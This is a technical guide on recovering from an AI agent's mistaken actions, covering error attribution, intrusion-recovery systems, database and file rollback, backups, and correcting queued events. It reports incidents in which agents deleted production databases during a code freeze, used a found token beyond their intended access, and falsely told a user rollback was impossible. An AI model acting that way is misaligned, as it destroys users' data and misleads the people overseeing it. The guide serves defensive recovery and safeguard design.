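How broadly to search for affected orders depends on how they will be repaired. If an employee checks each order before repairing it, a broad search is safer, because a spurious link wastes a few minutes while a missing one could lose the company a customer. If a program repairs everything on the list automatically, the list needs to be more precise, because the program will act on every spurious link.

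Staff can look for missing links by comparing the lineage records with logs from other systems. If the lineage records contain 588 refunds and the payment provider lists 600 under the agent's account, 12 are missing from the records. This works only if the agent has its own account. If employees issue refunds through the same account, the provider's list might contain 615, and staff would have to work out which 15 the employees issued.

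Manual investigation has the same two weaknesses. The MIT thesis *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications* notes that administrators can spend days cleaning up after an attack without a guarantee that they have found every trace or kept every legitimate change.

### Locating the step where a run went wrong

A backward search needs a starting point, such as a cancelled order, but sometimes people know only that a long run failed. They could ask a language model which step caused the failure, but the answers are often wrong and come without a reliable measure of uncertainty.

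*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for a series of consecutive steps containing the decisive error, defined as the earliest error that the agents cannot recover from. The user chooses how often the series should contain this error, for example 80% of the time. Setting up the method requires a collection of failed runs in which the decisive error is already known.

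One version of the method works as follows:

1. A language model gives each step a score for how likely it is to be the error.
2. The score of a series is the sum of its steps' scores, divided by the number of steps in the whole run.
3. For each known failure, the program calculates the score of the series from the decisive error to the end of the run.
4. It sorts these scores and takes one of them as a threshold. With 99 known failures and a target of 80%, it takes the 80th smallest.
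5. For a new failure, it returns the longest series that reaches the end of the run without exceeding the threshold.

Suppose a new run has five steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.28. The last step alone gives 0.1 ÷ 5 = 0.02. Adding the fourth step brings the total to 0.08, and adding the third brings it to 0.26. Adding the second would bring it to 0.30, which is above the threshold, so the program returns steps three to five.

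The guarantee comes from ranking the new failure's score among those of the 99 known failures. If the new failure is like the known ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so there is an 80% chance that it is among the lowest 80 and the series includes the decisive error. This holds even if the language model's scores are poor, although poor scores can make the series longer. Other versions of the method remove steps from the end of the run, or from both ends.

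The guarantee held in the researchers' tests, but the practical gain was small. On 184 real runs in which people had marked the decisive error, the best version removed an average of 31% of the steps at a target of 80%. That version removes steps only from the end of a run, so the remaining series always starts at the first step. This could save a person some reading, but an agent sent back to the start of the series would have to redo the whole run.

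Feng and colleagues also tested whether agents could recover by going back and trying again. They used three sets of 100 failed attempts at school mathematics problems, whose deliberately introduced errors tended to come early, in the middle or late. One method restarted from the single most suspicious step, and the other from the beginning of the series.

| Where most errors were | Success from the most suspicious step | Success from the start of the series |
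|---|---|---|
| Early | 76% | 77% |
| Middle | 67% | 68% |
| Late | 71% | 75% |

The differences are within the margin of variation. The single-step method went back far enough slightly more often for middle and late errors, in 86% of cases compared with 81% and 82%. Its drawback is that it offers no guarantee for the next set of runs.

A mathematics problem is also an easy case because the agents can start again with nothing outside them to undo. Sending the retailer's agent back to an earlier step would reset its context but leave 600 orders cancelled. The method also assumes that each run has one decisive error and that someone already knows the run failed, but the retailer's run appeared to succeed. The faulty memory entry existed before the run began, so a search within the run would at best find the step where the agent read it. Staff would have to check earlier records to find out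 who or what wrote it.

### Selective undo after an intrusion

Security researchers faced a similar problem before language-model agents existed. After a break-in, the intruder's changes to a computer are mixed with those of legitimate users, and restoring a backup would remove both. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system that removes the intruder's changes and keeps the rest.

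During normal operation, Retro records how actions and data on a desktop computer or server depend on each other. When an administrator identifies an unwanted action, Retro rolls back its direct effects, then reruns the legitimate actions that those effects influenced. If an intruder changes a price list and an employee's program uses it to calculate an invoice, Retro's approach would restore the price list and rerun the program to produce a correct invoice. Simply deleting the invoice would lose the employee's work.

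Warp, described in *Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011), applies this approach to web applications. It rolls the affected parts of a database back to a version from before the attack, then replays the legitimate actions that followed. Administrators can also apply a security fix retroactively without first finding the attack, because Warp replays earlier activity as if the fix had already been in place.

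The retailer would like to do the same with its memory entry by replaying the 40 minutes with a limit of 15 days. In principle, this would cancel the 180 orders that were late enough and leave the other 420 alone. But Retro and Warp require a lot of control over the systems they repair.

Recovery systems such as Warp have to record dependencies before anything goes wrong. On a server running MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, Warp reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 24% to 27% and used 2 to 3.2 GB of storage a day. According to GUI Testing Wiki's reading notes on *intrusion recovery for database backed web applications*, Warp also assumes that the attacker has not damaged its log or taken over the web server or database. It needs a browser extension to record users' actions in detail, and the application's code must stay the same apart from security fixes. An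 administrator has to resolve conflicts between the repaired data and later changes. Warp can't undo the exposure of private information, but it can help identify the users affected.

Recovery is harder when it involves more than one machine. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, 2012) extends Retro to groups of computers, where the software also has to follow dependencies across the network and repair connections between machines. *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, which passes repairs between separate web services even when some are unavailable. This requires the services to cooperate, and a retailer can't make its customers' banks install recovery software.

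Replaying an agent is less predictable than replaying an ordinary program. Even with a corrected memory, the model might word a request differently or make a different choice, and if its tools are live, its new requests would issue new refunds and send new emails. When the rule is as simple as the retailer's, applying the correct rule directly to the recorded data is safer than replaying the agent.

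### Which of the 600 cancellations were mistakes

The lineage records correctly link the faulty memory entry to all 600 cancellations, because the agent read the entry and applied the 5-day limit every time. But they can't show which cancellations were wrong, since 180 of the orders would also have been cancelled under the correct limit. To identify the wrong ones, staff need to know how late each order was.

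| Delay when the agent decided | Orders | Agent's 5-day limit | Correct 15-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 days, up to 15 | 420 | Cancel | Keep |
| More than 15 days | 180 | Cancel | Cancel |

If staff treated every linked cancellation as a mistake, they would reopen 180 orders that the retailer meant to cancel and try to take back $14,400 in correct refunds. Even a perfect lineage record would not prevent this error, because a cancellation can be correct even when it is genuinely linked to a faulty cause.

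The record also doesn't contain the correct limit. The record for order 3172 looks fine on its own, because the order was 8 days late and the memory entry told the agent to cancel anything more than 5 days late. Someone has to compare the entry with the retailer's actual policy to see the problem.

Lineage records can help staff judge a cancellation by how late the order was when the agent cancelled it. An order that was exactly 15 days late then will be 16 days late the next day. If staff use the later figure, they will count the cancellation as correct, although the agent had no reason to make it at the time. A record of the delay the agent read would prevent this mistake. If the record only links to the order table, staff may have to work out the earlier delay from the promised delivery date.

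Many decisions don't have such a clear test. If the agent had cancelled orders because customers "seemed unhappy", staff could trace every cancellation but would still have to read 600 conversations to decide which cancellations were justified.

### What the links leave out

Once staff have the list of 420 orders, they still need each order's old status, which lineage may not contain. The record for order 3172 includes "awaiting stock" only because the software saved the old status before the change. If the tool had written "cancelled" over it without saving it, complete links would lead staff to the right row but not show them what to put back. They could not safely restore the same status to every order, because some might have been waiting for stock and others ready to ship.

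The recorded new value can also be out of date, because it dates from 10:14. Staff have to reread each row just before they repair it, in case it is one of the 50 that employees have since edited.

The permission field records only what the agent was allowed to do. Permission to issue a refund does not include permission to charge the customer's card again, and an employee who can cancel orders may not be able to reopen them, or there may be no tool for doing so. Darapaneni and colleagues propose that every tool with a reversible effect come with a compensating action, which the developer names in the agent's configuration. A lineage record could then point to a repair, but only if someone had already built it.

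The links also cover only the systems that record them. If the warehouse's software does not record lineage, the retailer's records end when the agent publishes a cancellation event. Staff would learn that the goods from 40 orders have gone to other buyers only by asking the warehouse which events it has read. No system would show that a customer read the email and bought the same product elsewhere. Darapaneni and colleagues write that whether something is reversible is "a judgement about the world, not the database".

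Research on agents has focused more on tracking information than on rollback. *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works, of which 153 deal with provenance (where information came from) and 88 with auditing how an agent used it. Only 27 offer any rollback mechanism, and that count includes reverting an agent's stored information, compensating for a partly completed task and undoing an effect on the outside world.

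The survey presents its counts as estimates for only the works it selected. But most of its search rounds targeted rollback and related subjects, so the low number is unlikely to come from a failure to look for them. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeded after corruption or how much it cost. A retailer therefore can't take a success rate from this literature and has to test recovery in its own systems before relying on it.

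## Undoing changes to databases and files

The retailer's staff now have a list of 420 orders that the agent should not have cancelled, and they want the old statuses back in the order table. A database usually offers four ways to do this.

| Option | What it needs | How long it is available | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the open transaction | A transaction that nobody has committed | Until the commit | Every change in that transaction, right or wrong |
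| Reverse selected rows | A list of the rows and their old values | As long as somebody keeps the old values | Nothing, if nobody has edited the rows since |
| Recover a separate copy and merge from it | A backup, a complete change log and a spare server | As long as somebody keeps the backup and the log | Nothing until the merge, which can overwrite later writes if it is careless |
| Restore everything | A usable backup | As long as somebody keeps the backup | Every later write in the database |

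### Discarding an open transaction

ROLLBACK can discard an open transaction without anyone knowing the old values, but the retailer couldn't use it because the agent's tool committed each cancellation as it went. A different tool could have grouped the cancellations in one transaction and counted them before COMMIT. If the retailer normally cancels about 20 orders a day, a count of 600 would have been enough reason to stop.

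Such a check has to be quick. Anyone else who tries to change one of the 600 orders has to wait until the transaction ends, so staff can't leave it open all afternoon while a manager decides. ROLLBACK would also have discarded the 180 correct cancellations, and somebody would have had to redo them.

### Reversing selected rows

After the commit, staff can write the old status back into each row if somebody saved it. The agent's tool can do this by copying the old status to a separate table and then changing the order, all in a single transaction, so the database never keeps the change without the saved value. Avinash Rajeev of the consulting firm PwC told IT Brew he would use a similar method, in which an ordinary script, not the agent, carries out critical database updates and writes an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact inverse operation.

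The old value alone is not enough, because an employee may have edited the order in the meantime. The repair should therefore restore an order only if the row is still as the agent left it. For order 3172, the statement could look like this:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'awaiting stock', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 3172
  AND status = 'cancelled'
  AND version = 8;
```

The retailer's software raises the version number by one whenever anybody changes the row. The agent's cancellation raised it from 7 to 8, so a row still at version 8 has not changed since. The database reports how many rows the statement updated, which is one if the order was restored and zero if the statement left the row alone because somebody had edited it.

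Checking only the status would miss some later writes. An employee might have corrected the delivery address and left the status at "cancelled", or reopened an order and then cancelled it again at the customer's request. If the table has no version numbers, staff can compare every column with the values the agent left. That would catch the new address but not the second cancellation.

The check and the change also belong in one statement. If a program read the row first and wrote to it a moment later, it could overwrite an edit that an employee saved in between.

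To repair all the orders at once, staff can put the order numbers, the old statuses and the versions the agent left into a table called `repair_list`:

```sql
UPDATE orders AS o
SET status = r.old_status, version = o.version + 1
FROM repair_list AS r
WHERE o.id = r.order_id
  AND o.status = 'cancelled'
  AND o.version = r.agent_version
RETURNING o.id;
```

This statement restores 370 of the 420 orders and lists their numbers. Staff can safely run it again if the connection breaks, because the restored rows no longer meet its conditions. It checks only the order table, so staff have to deal separately with the 40 orders that should stay cancelled because their goods have gone to other buyers.

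An employee has to review the 50 edited orders. If a colleague only corrected an address, the reviewer can restore the status and keep the new address. If a colleague has already entered a replacement order for the customer, restoring the old one would send the goods twice. More orders need review as time passes. After three hours, employees had edited about one in eight of the wrong rows, and after a week they could have edited most of them.

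Waghmare and Sufi tested a conditional update of this kind in SQLite. They saved the old value, had the agent's tool change it, and then tried to reverse the change. The reversal worked when nobody else had made a change or when somebody had edited a different row. When somebody had edited the same row, the update matched no rows, so the later value survived.

In an earlier test, deleting a new table had also erased a second user's row. With a similar safeguard added, the program detected the row and left the table for a person to deal with. Each of these tests used only two short texts, and the edits came one after another, so the tests do not show what happens when an edit and a repair occur at the same time.

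### Recovering a copy from a backup and a change log

If nobody saved the old statuses, a backup may contain them. A nightly backup alone is often too old, because it lacks changes made between the backup and the agent's run. Point-in-time recovery restores those changes from the database's log.

PostgreSQL records each change in a "write-ahead log" before applying it to the data files. Pigsty's *How PITR Works*, a guide to the method, describes point-in-time recovery as a combination of a snapshot, the history since then, and a target where the replay should stop. Suppose the agent's run began at 10:00 and the last full backup dates from 02:00. The recovery would go as follows:

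1. Before anything goes wrong, an operator takes a base backup, which is a copy of all the database's files, and has the server archive its log in another place.
2. After the mistake, staff choose a target just before the first cancellation, such as 09:59:59.
3. They load the base backup onto a separate server and leave the live database running.
4. The separate server replays the archived log from 02:00, repeating every change in its original order.
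5. It stops at the target. The copy now contains the order table as it was just before the run.
6. Staff look up the old statuses of the 420 orders in the copy, add them to the repair list and run the conditional update on the live database.

If the database runs scheduled jobs, staff should switch them off in the copy, or the copy may send reports and reminders too. If a software release has changed the table's columns since the backup, staff also have to convert the old rows.

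The base backup can be slightly inconsistent, for example because some files changed while the operator was copying others. According to the PostgreSQL manual, replaying the log corrects this, much as in crash recovery. A plain disk snapshot may lack that safeguard. The University of Michigan's *Container Service* documentation warns that databases, message queues and search indexes may need extra steps to be backed up consistently while programs are writing to them, and advises teams to also consider each application's own backup method.

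The replay can stop early, but it can't skip the agent's changes and apply everyone else's. Recovering to a point before the mistake therefore also leaves out the legitimate work that followed, which is why it helps to recover a separate copy and take only the necessary values from it.

Even those values need a check, because the agent did not cancel all the orders at 10:00. Suppose an employee changed order 3200 from "awaiting stock" to "ready to ship" at 10:05, and the agent cancelled it at 10:20. The copy from 09:59:59 would still have "awaiting stock", and the conditional update would write that value back without warning, because nobody has edited the row since the agent did. Staff can catch this by comparing version numbers. If the row was at version 8 after the agent's change, the copy should have version 7, and version 6 would mean that another change came in between. Staff could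 then replay the log on the copy up to 10:19 and read the status again. Values that the tool saved at the moment of each change don't have this problem.

#### How long the recovery window lasts

With a complete log, PostgreSQL can return to any moment since the base backup, so how far back it can go depends on how long somebody keeps the backup and the log. Hosting companies often decide this for their customers. Railway, which hosts databases and other software, kept daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days in early 2026, according to its guide *Backups*. If staff found a mistake after two weeks, the daily backups from before it would be gone, and the latest weekly backup from before the mistake could be up to seven days older than it. Railway also offers point-in-time recovery for PostgreSQL, which covers mistakes that fall between two snapshots, and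 keeps the archived log in a separate storage area.

The window for recovery starts when the mistake happens, not when someone discovers it, and backups made after the mistake don't help. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, mycal2, a Railway customer, asked for help with a restore that kept failing. The support team eventually found that the data had disappeared from the database before the oldest backup, so every backup contained an empty database. They recovered the data another way, but customers can't count on that. The case also shows why it is worth occasionally opening a backup to check that the rows are there.

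### Restoring everything

Replacing the live database with a backup doesn't require listing the affected rows or judging individual orders. But it would be a bad choice for the retailer, because it would also undo the 180 correct cancellations and everybody's later work.

A full restore makes sense if the database is gone, or if the damage is so widespread and so little work has been done since the backup that re-entering that work is easier than repairing the rows. Staff should still keep the damaged database, because it may hold the only copy of the later writes. Railway's restore procedure puts the backup on a new volume (a virtual disk) and detaches the old volume without deleting it. Nothing changes until somebody reviews the restore and clicks "Deploy". However, restoring a backup also removes all newer backups, so somebody who restores Monday's and then realises that Wednesday's was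 fine can no longer use Wednesday's.

### Side effects inside the database

Restoring the right values to the right rows may still leave the database in a different state from before, partly because of triggers, which are small programs that the database runs automatically when a row changes. Suppose the retailer has a trigger that adds the goods from a cancelled order to the available stock. Restoring the order's old status does not subtract those goods from the stock count unless another trigger does so. If each of the 370 restored orders was for one item, the count would be 370 too high, and the shop would sell goods it had already promised to somebody. Other triggers, such as one that tells a customer about every change to an order, can cause trouble by running during the repair. Staff can switch triggers off for the repair, but they need to read each one first because some keep the records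 consistent.

Deletions can spread in a similar way. In a cascading delete, the database also removes every row that depends on the deleted one. If an agent deletes a customer, the customer's 12 orders and their items may be deleted too, while the tool reports only one deleted row. Saved values are complete only if they include the dependent rows. Staff also have to restore the customer before the orders, because the database will reject an order whose customer doesn't exist.

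New rows usually get their identifiers from a counter. If an agent deletes order 3172 and an employee enters it again through the normal form, it might become order 9051, and the customer's invoice would refer to an order that no longer exists. Staff can avoid this by inserting the row with its old number. The counter doesn't normally go back, and in PostgreSQL even ROLLBACK doesn't reset it, so discarding an open transaction can leave a gap in the numbering. This is usually harmless, although accountants may want an explanation for a missing invoice number. The empty internal table that Waghmare and Sufi found in SQLite after deleting a new table was also meant to hold such a counter. When they repeated the test with a table that had no counter, nothing was left behind.

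Many databases also have replicas, which are other servers that keep a current copy of the data. Arenadata's *Continuous archiving and point-in-time recovery (PITR)* explains that a second machine can stay up to date by loading the same base backup and continuously receiving the log. A replica protects the company if the main server's disk fails, but not if an agent makes a mistake, because the log also carries the wrong cancellations to the replica, usually within seconds. A repair of selected rows reaches the replicas in the same way. After a full restore, though, staff generally have to rebuild or rewind the replicas, because the replicas have already applied changes that the restored server no longer contains. Reports and search indexes that other programs built from the wrong data stay wrong until somebody refreshes them.

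### Files and later edits

A text file has no rows or version numbers, so a program undoing one edit has to work out which lines that edit changed. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of doing this. In each test, they saved a file, let an agent's tool edit it, and then ran the rollback. In some tests, they also edited the file themselves between the tool's edit and the rollback.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
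|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Later edit to the same line | Later edit lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

The results were the same for all four versions of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings. Restoring the whole file therefore erased later work in all eight cases that had any. In another scenario, the program could not save the original, so the system withheld the agent's edit.

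A three-way merge can undo an agent's edit to a file and keep later edits by comparing the original and current versions with the agent's. Suppose the agent changes a price in the first paragraph from $40 to $50, and a colleague then rewrites the third paragraph. The original differs from the agent's version only in the first paragraph, and the current version differs only in the third, so the merge can restore the $40 and keep the colleague's text. If the colleague had changed the price to $45 instead, the program would have no basis for choosing between $40 and $45, and a person would have to decide.

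Edits in different places can still depend on each other. If the colleague's third paragraph used the $50 price to work out a total, the merged file would contain the right price and a wrong total, and the program would report success. The experiment did not cover this case and involved only short text files. Merging works less well for images or spreadsheets, which have no lines to compare.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested Git, a program that developers use to keep their files' history as a series of saved versions. A common way to undo the latest version is to move the project back by one version. This worked in the ordinary case, but when a contributor had saved a version after the agent's, the same command removed the contributor's version from the project's current history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on the disk, so the work was not lost. Checking that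 the agent's version was still the latest prevented this error. In another test, the agent had saved its version while Git was merging two lines of work. The undo restored the files but lost Git's record that the merge was in progress.

Recovering a deleted file depends on whether another copy exists. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes, and it deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. Claude admitted the deletion and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox, a file-syncing service. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the files were later recovered from there. Syncing services generally copy deletions to every device, so they work as a backup only while they keep deleted files.

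### Two deleted production databases

#### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live production database during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had wrongly told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database.

Accounts differ slightly on how he got the data back. Fortune (2025) wrote that he recovered it manually, while a Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the company's "checkpoints" (saved states of a project) had reversed the deletion. Lemkin posted that the rollback worked, which supports the spokesperson's account. The spokesperson also said that the agent had "hallucinated" when it claimed a restore was impossible, and that Replit now has it search the company's documentation before answering.

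The rollback was a full restore. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, it reverts the user's own edits as well as the agent's, along with database changes and the conversation with the agent. Anyone investigating the mistake would want to copy that conversation before rolling back. Replit's chief executive later announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

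#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its database with Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent ran into a problem with login details in a test environment and tried to solve it by deleting a volume, assuming that this would affect only the test environment. The volume contained the production database, and a single call deleted both the database and its backups.

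The call succeeded because the agent had found a token on the user's computer that gave access to the whole Railway account. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company's dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but its API, which the agent used, carried them out immediately.

The deleted data appears to have been recovered, although early reports described a permanent loss. Jacobs wrote that the newest usable backup was three months old and that Crane was helping customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails. Techzine also reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the previous few months. However, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post of 27 April in which Crane says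 that Railway has recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both sides had confirmed the recovery. Railway had an interest in reporting a recovery, but Crane's confirmation is credible because he had publicly blamed the company two days before his post. The disruption still lasted about 30 hours.

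The backups were apparently not fully deleted. Abdelwahab writes that the call triggered a cascading delete, which made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, but Abdelwahab does not say whether the recovery used them.

#### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

If the same call can delete the data and its backups, the backups protect against a broken disk but not against an agent. Backups should be in separate storage, and the agent's credentials should not be able to delete them. Delaying all deletions gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it also delays the deletion of backups.

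This kind of delay covers only the deletion of a volume, and an agent can also empty a database without deleting its volume. In *Production Data Loss* (2026), another Railway customer, muckenhammer-create, asked for help after accidentally replacing a volume. The reply in the support forum was that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period but a wiped one does not, and that customers must turn on regular backups themselves.

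An agent seems to have caused a loss like this in July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post, so the evidence is second-hand. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a tool that needs a scratch database and empties it before use, but gave the tool the live database's address. The tool reset all 22 tables. The developer recovered part of the data from backups and other sources and had to rebuild the rest.

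## Undoing messages in queues and event streams

Repairing the order table restored 370 orders, but the warehouse's software does not read that table. It acts on the cancellation events that the agent published, each of which is a separate copy of the information. Restoring or deleting the row for order 3172 does not withdraw its event, so the warehouse may still put the goods back on sale.

News of the repair may not reach the warehouse either. If the retailer's order software publishes an event whenever an order changes, staff who write to the table directly bypass that software, and the warehouse receives no event. Some companies instead run a program that publishes every change recorded in the database's log. That program would publish 370 events for the repair, and if staff also published their own, the warehouse would receive two for each order.

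### Queues and retained logs

A queue normally holds a message until a program has dealt with it. Amazon SQS, a queue service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, works this way. AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* explains that when a program that reads messages (a consumer) receives one, the message stays in the queue until the consumer deletes it, but is hidden from other consumers for a set time. If the consumer crashes before deleting the message, another consumer can receive it once that time runs out.

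Apache Kafka, an open-source system for event streams, keeps messages after consumers have read them. According to the *Design* section of its documentation, Kafka adds each message to the end of a log and can retain it for a relatively long period, such as a week. A topic, or stream of messages, consists of one or more of these logs, called partitions. Each message has an offset, a number that marks its place in the partition, and a consumer's position is the offset of the next message it will read. The warehouse might be at offset 5,200 while a program that compiles sales reports is at 5,600.

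One program can therefore have already acted on an event in a log while another has yet to process it. At the retailer, 120 events are waiting only for the warehouse, and the reporting program may already have counted all 420 wrong cancellations. With SQS, each application usually has its own queue with a copy of every event, so staff have to clean up each queue separately.

| State of the wrong event | In SQS | In Kafka | What staff can do |
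|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Visible in the queue | At or after the consumer's position | Remove it, or make the consumer skip it |
| Being processed | Hidden until the consumer deletes it or the timeout ends | Read, but the consumer may not have saved its new position | Stop the consumer and check what it has done |
| Consumed | Gone from the queue | Still in the log, before the consumer's position | Publish a correcting event |

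### Finding out what the consumer has done

Staff should get the figure of 300 from the warehouse's own list of cancelled orders, because neither the queue nor the saved position shows exactly which events the warehouse has acted on. An SQS consumer that does the work and crashes before deleting the message leaves a message that looks unprocessed. A Kafka consumer that processes events before saving its position may have acted on some events beyond that position, while one that saves its position first may have skipped some before it.

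Delayed retries can also mislead staff. AWS's *Processing messages in a timely manner in Amazon SQS* gives the example of a task that takes 10 seconds. If the timeout is 15 minutes and the first attempt fails, there is a long wait before the message becomes available again. If the timeout is 2 seconds, another consumer receives the message while the first is still working on it. With the 15-minute timeout, a queue could look empty just after staff stop the consumers, but contain wrong cancellations again 15 minutes later.

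The whole repair could go as follows:

1. Pause the warehouse's consumers, let them finish the messages they hold, and wait for one full timeout.
2. Copy the waiting messages to a file and compare them with the list of 420 wrong cancellations.
3. Remove the wrong ones, or make the consumer skip them.
4. Publish correcting events for the cancellations that the warehouse has already carried out.
5. Resume the consumers and check the first few orders by hand.

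The pause can't last indefinitely, because messages expire even if nobody has read them. If a queue keeps messages for four days, a pause over a long weekend could lose new orders.

### Removing the events still waiting

Suppose 50 of the 180 correct cancellations are waiting in the queue alongside the 120 wrong ones, mixed with new orders and changes of address. The SQS purge command would delete all of them. The warehouse would pack 50 orders that the retailer had rightly cancelled and refunded, and would never learn of the new orders. AWS warns that a purge also deletes messages that consumers are processing, that deleted messages can't be retrieved, and that messages sent during the purge, which can take 60 seconds, may be deleted too.

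SQS doesn't let a consumer fetch a specific message, such as the one about order 3172. Staff need a small program that receives every waiting message, deletes the wrong ones and leaves the rest to reappear when the visibility timeout ends. The timeout has to be longer than the whole pass through the queue, or the program will keep receiving messages it has already checked. The program should also match each event's identifier, not just the order number, because the customer may since have cancelled the same order.

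Sorting can send valid messages to a dead-letter queue, a separate queue for messages that consumers have repeatedly failed to process. Barking Iguana's *How to Stop SQS Duplicate Processing with Visibility Timeout* explains that SQS can count how often consumers have received a message without deleting it, and move the message to a dead-letter queue once the count passes a limit. The article suggests a limit of 5, which a few rounds of sorting could exceed.

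Kafka's command for deleting messages removes everything before a chosen offset, according to *KIP 204*, Apache Kafka's proposal to add the command to its administration software. Using it on the waiting events would also delete valid messages, for every program that reads the topic. Moving the warehouse's position forward would not affect the other programs, but the warehouse would still miss the 50 correct cancellations. It is safer to leave the log alone and give the warehouse's consumer a list of 120 event identifiers to ignore. This is quick only if the developers have already built the consumer to accept such a list.

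Kafka's newer share groups let consumers handle messages one at a time. A consumer locks a message, for 30 seconds by default, and can then accept it, release it for another attempt or reject it permanently. It could reject the 120 wrong events and accept the rest without affecting other groups. Apache Kafka (2026) announced in February that share groups were ready for production use in version 4.2. However, share groups do not preserve the order of messages, according to Conduktor's *Kafka 4.3*.

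### Correcting the events already consumed

For the 300 events that the warehouse has read, the retailer has to publish a new event that compensates for the old one. The correction for order 3172 might contain these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event | 88412 |
| Type | Cancellation withdrawn |
| Event it corrects | 71905 |
| Order | 3172 |
| Order version | 9 |
| Status | Awaiting stock |

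The warehouse's program needs a handler for this event, meaning code that runs when the event arrives. The handler would check that event 71905 is the reason the order is cancelled, reserve the goods again and report the result to the retailer. This should work for 260 of the 300 orders, because their goods have not gone to other buyers. For the other 40, simply reversing the cancellation would promise the same goods to two people, so the handler has to look for other stock and, if there is none, report that the order can't go ahead.

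Staff should decide what to do with the order itself before publishing a correction. If employees have edited the order, somebody has to review it before the correction goes out.

Removing the 120 waiting events first is safer than leaving them in place and publishing 420 corrections behind them. If the events stayed, the warehouse would cancel each of the 120 orders and reinstate it a little later, and somebody else could buy the goods in between.

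#### When the warehouse has no handler

A program may ignore an event whose type it doesn't recognize, and this is the hardest failure to notice. The retailer's database would list order 3172 as awaiting stock, and the warehouse's would list it as cancelled. Both programs would run normally, but nobody would send the goods. Staff would learn of the problem from the customer, unless they compared the two lists of orders.

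Other programs stop with an error. A Kafka consumer that keeps retrying the same event holds up every later event in that partition, including new orders from other customers. If the consumer reads from an SQS queue with a dead-letter queue, SQS would eventually move all 300 corrections there, which at least leaves a list of the ones that failed.

The retailer could use an event that the warehouse already understands, such as "order placed", with a new order number. But other programs may read that event too, so the payment software could charge the customer and the email software could send a second order confirmation. The warehouse might also have released the original goods, in which case it would put the customer last in line for new ones. It would be safer to send the warehouse's employees a list and ask them to reinstate the orders by hand. At two minutes an order, 300 orders would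 take ten hours.

If the warehouse's developers can write a handler in less time than that, they should install and test it before the retailer publishes anything. If the corrections have already gone out and the program ignored them, republishing them is easier than moving the consumer back to reread them.

### Corrections that arrive in the wrong order

A correction works only if the warehouse processes it after the cancellation. If it arrives first, the warehouse finds nothing to reinstate, and then the cancellation takes effect. Kafka preserves the sequence of events within a partition, and a producer can send all events about one order to the same partition by using the order number as their key. The correction should have the same key as the original event. Classmethod's *Organizing the behavior of visibility timeout and FIFO queues* notes that standard SQS queues do not guarantee message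 order, while SQS's FIFO ("first in, first out") queues do.

Version numbers give further protection. The agent's cancellation left order 3172 at version 8, and the repair raised it to 9. If the warehouse saves the highest version it has received for each order and ignores messages with a lower version, a late copy of the cancellation can't undo the repair.

Dead-letter queues can cause this problem in practice. Barking Iguana suggests keeping messages there for 14 days, the longest that SQS allows. Some of the wrong cancellations may have ended up there because of an unrelated fault in the warehouse's software. If a developer fixes the fault a week later and sends the failed messages back for processing, the warehouse will cancel orders that the retailer has already restored. Staff therefore have to search the dead-letter queue as well as the main one.

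If the warehouse had received no corrections for the 120 intercepted orders, the version check would not stop a late cancellation for any of them. The warehouse's records would still show version 7, so it would accept version 8 as an update. This is a reason to send corrections for those orders too, after removing the original events, as long as the handler can accept a withdrawal for an order it never cancelled.

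Dead-letter queues are less established in Kafka. Version 4.2 added support for them in Kafka Streams, a library for programs that process events, but Conduktor found no built-in support for share groups in 4.3. Apache Kafka's *Release Dates* lists that feature as planned for version 4.4, due no earlier than 9 September 2026. Many teams have built their own dead-letter queues, so staff may need to ask the developers where failed events go.

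### What happens when a consumer rewinds

Because Kafka keeps old messages, an operator can move a consumer back to an earlier offset and have it read them again. Apache Kafka's *KIP 122 Add Reset Consumer Group Offsets tooling* describes a command that can move the offset back or forward. By default, the command only prints the planned change. It does not work while the consumer is active, so the operator has to stop the consumer first.

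Rewinding a consumer doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose the warehouse adds one item to its stock count for each cancellation, and has already read 300 wrong cancellations and 130 correct ones. If staff rewound it to the start of the agent's run, it would read all 430 again and add 430 more items to the count, none of which exist.

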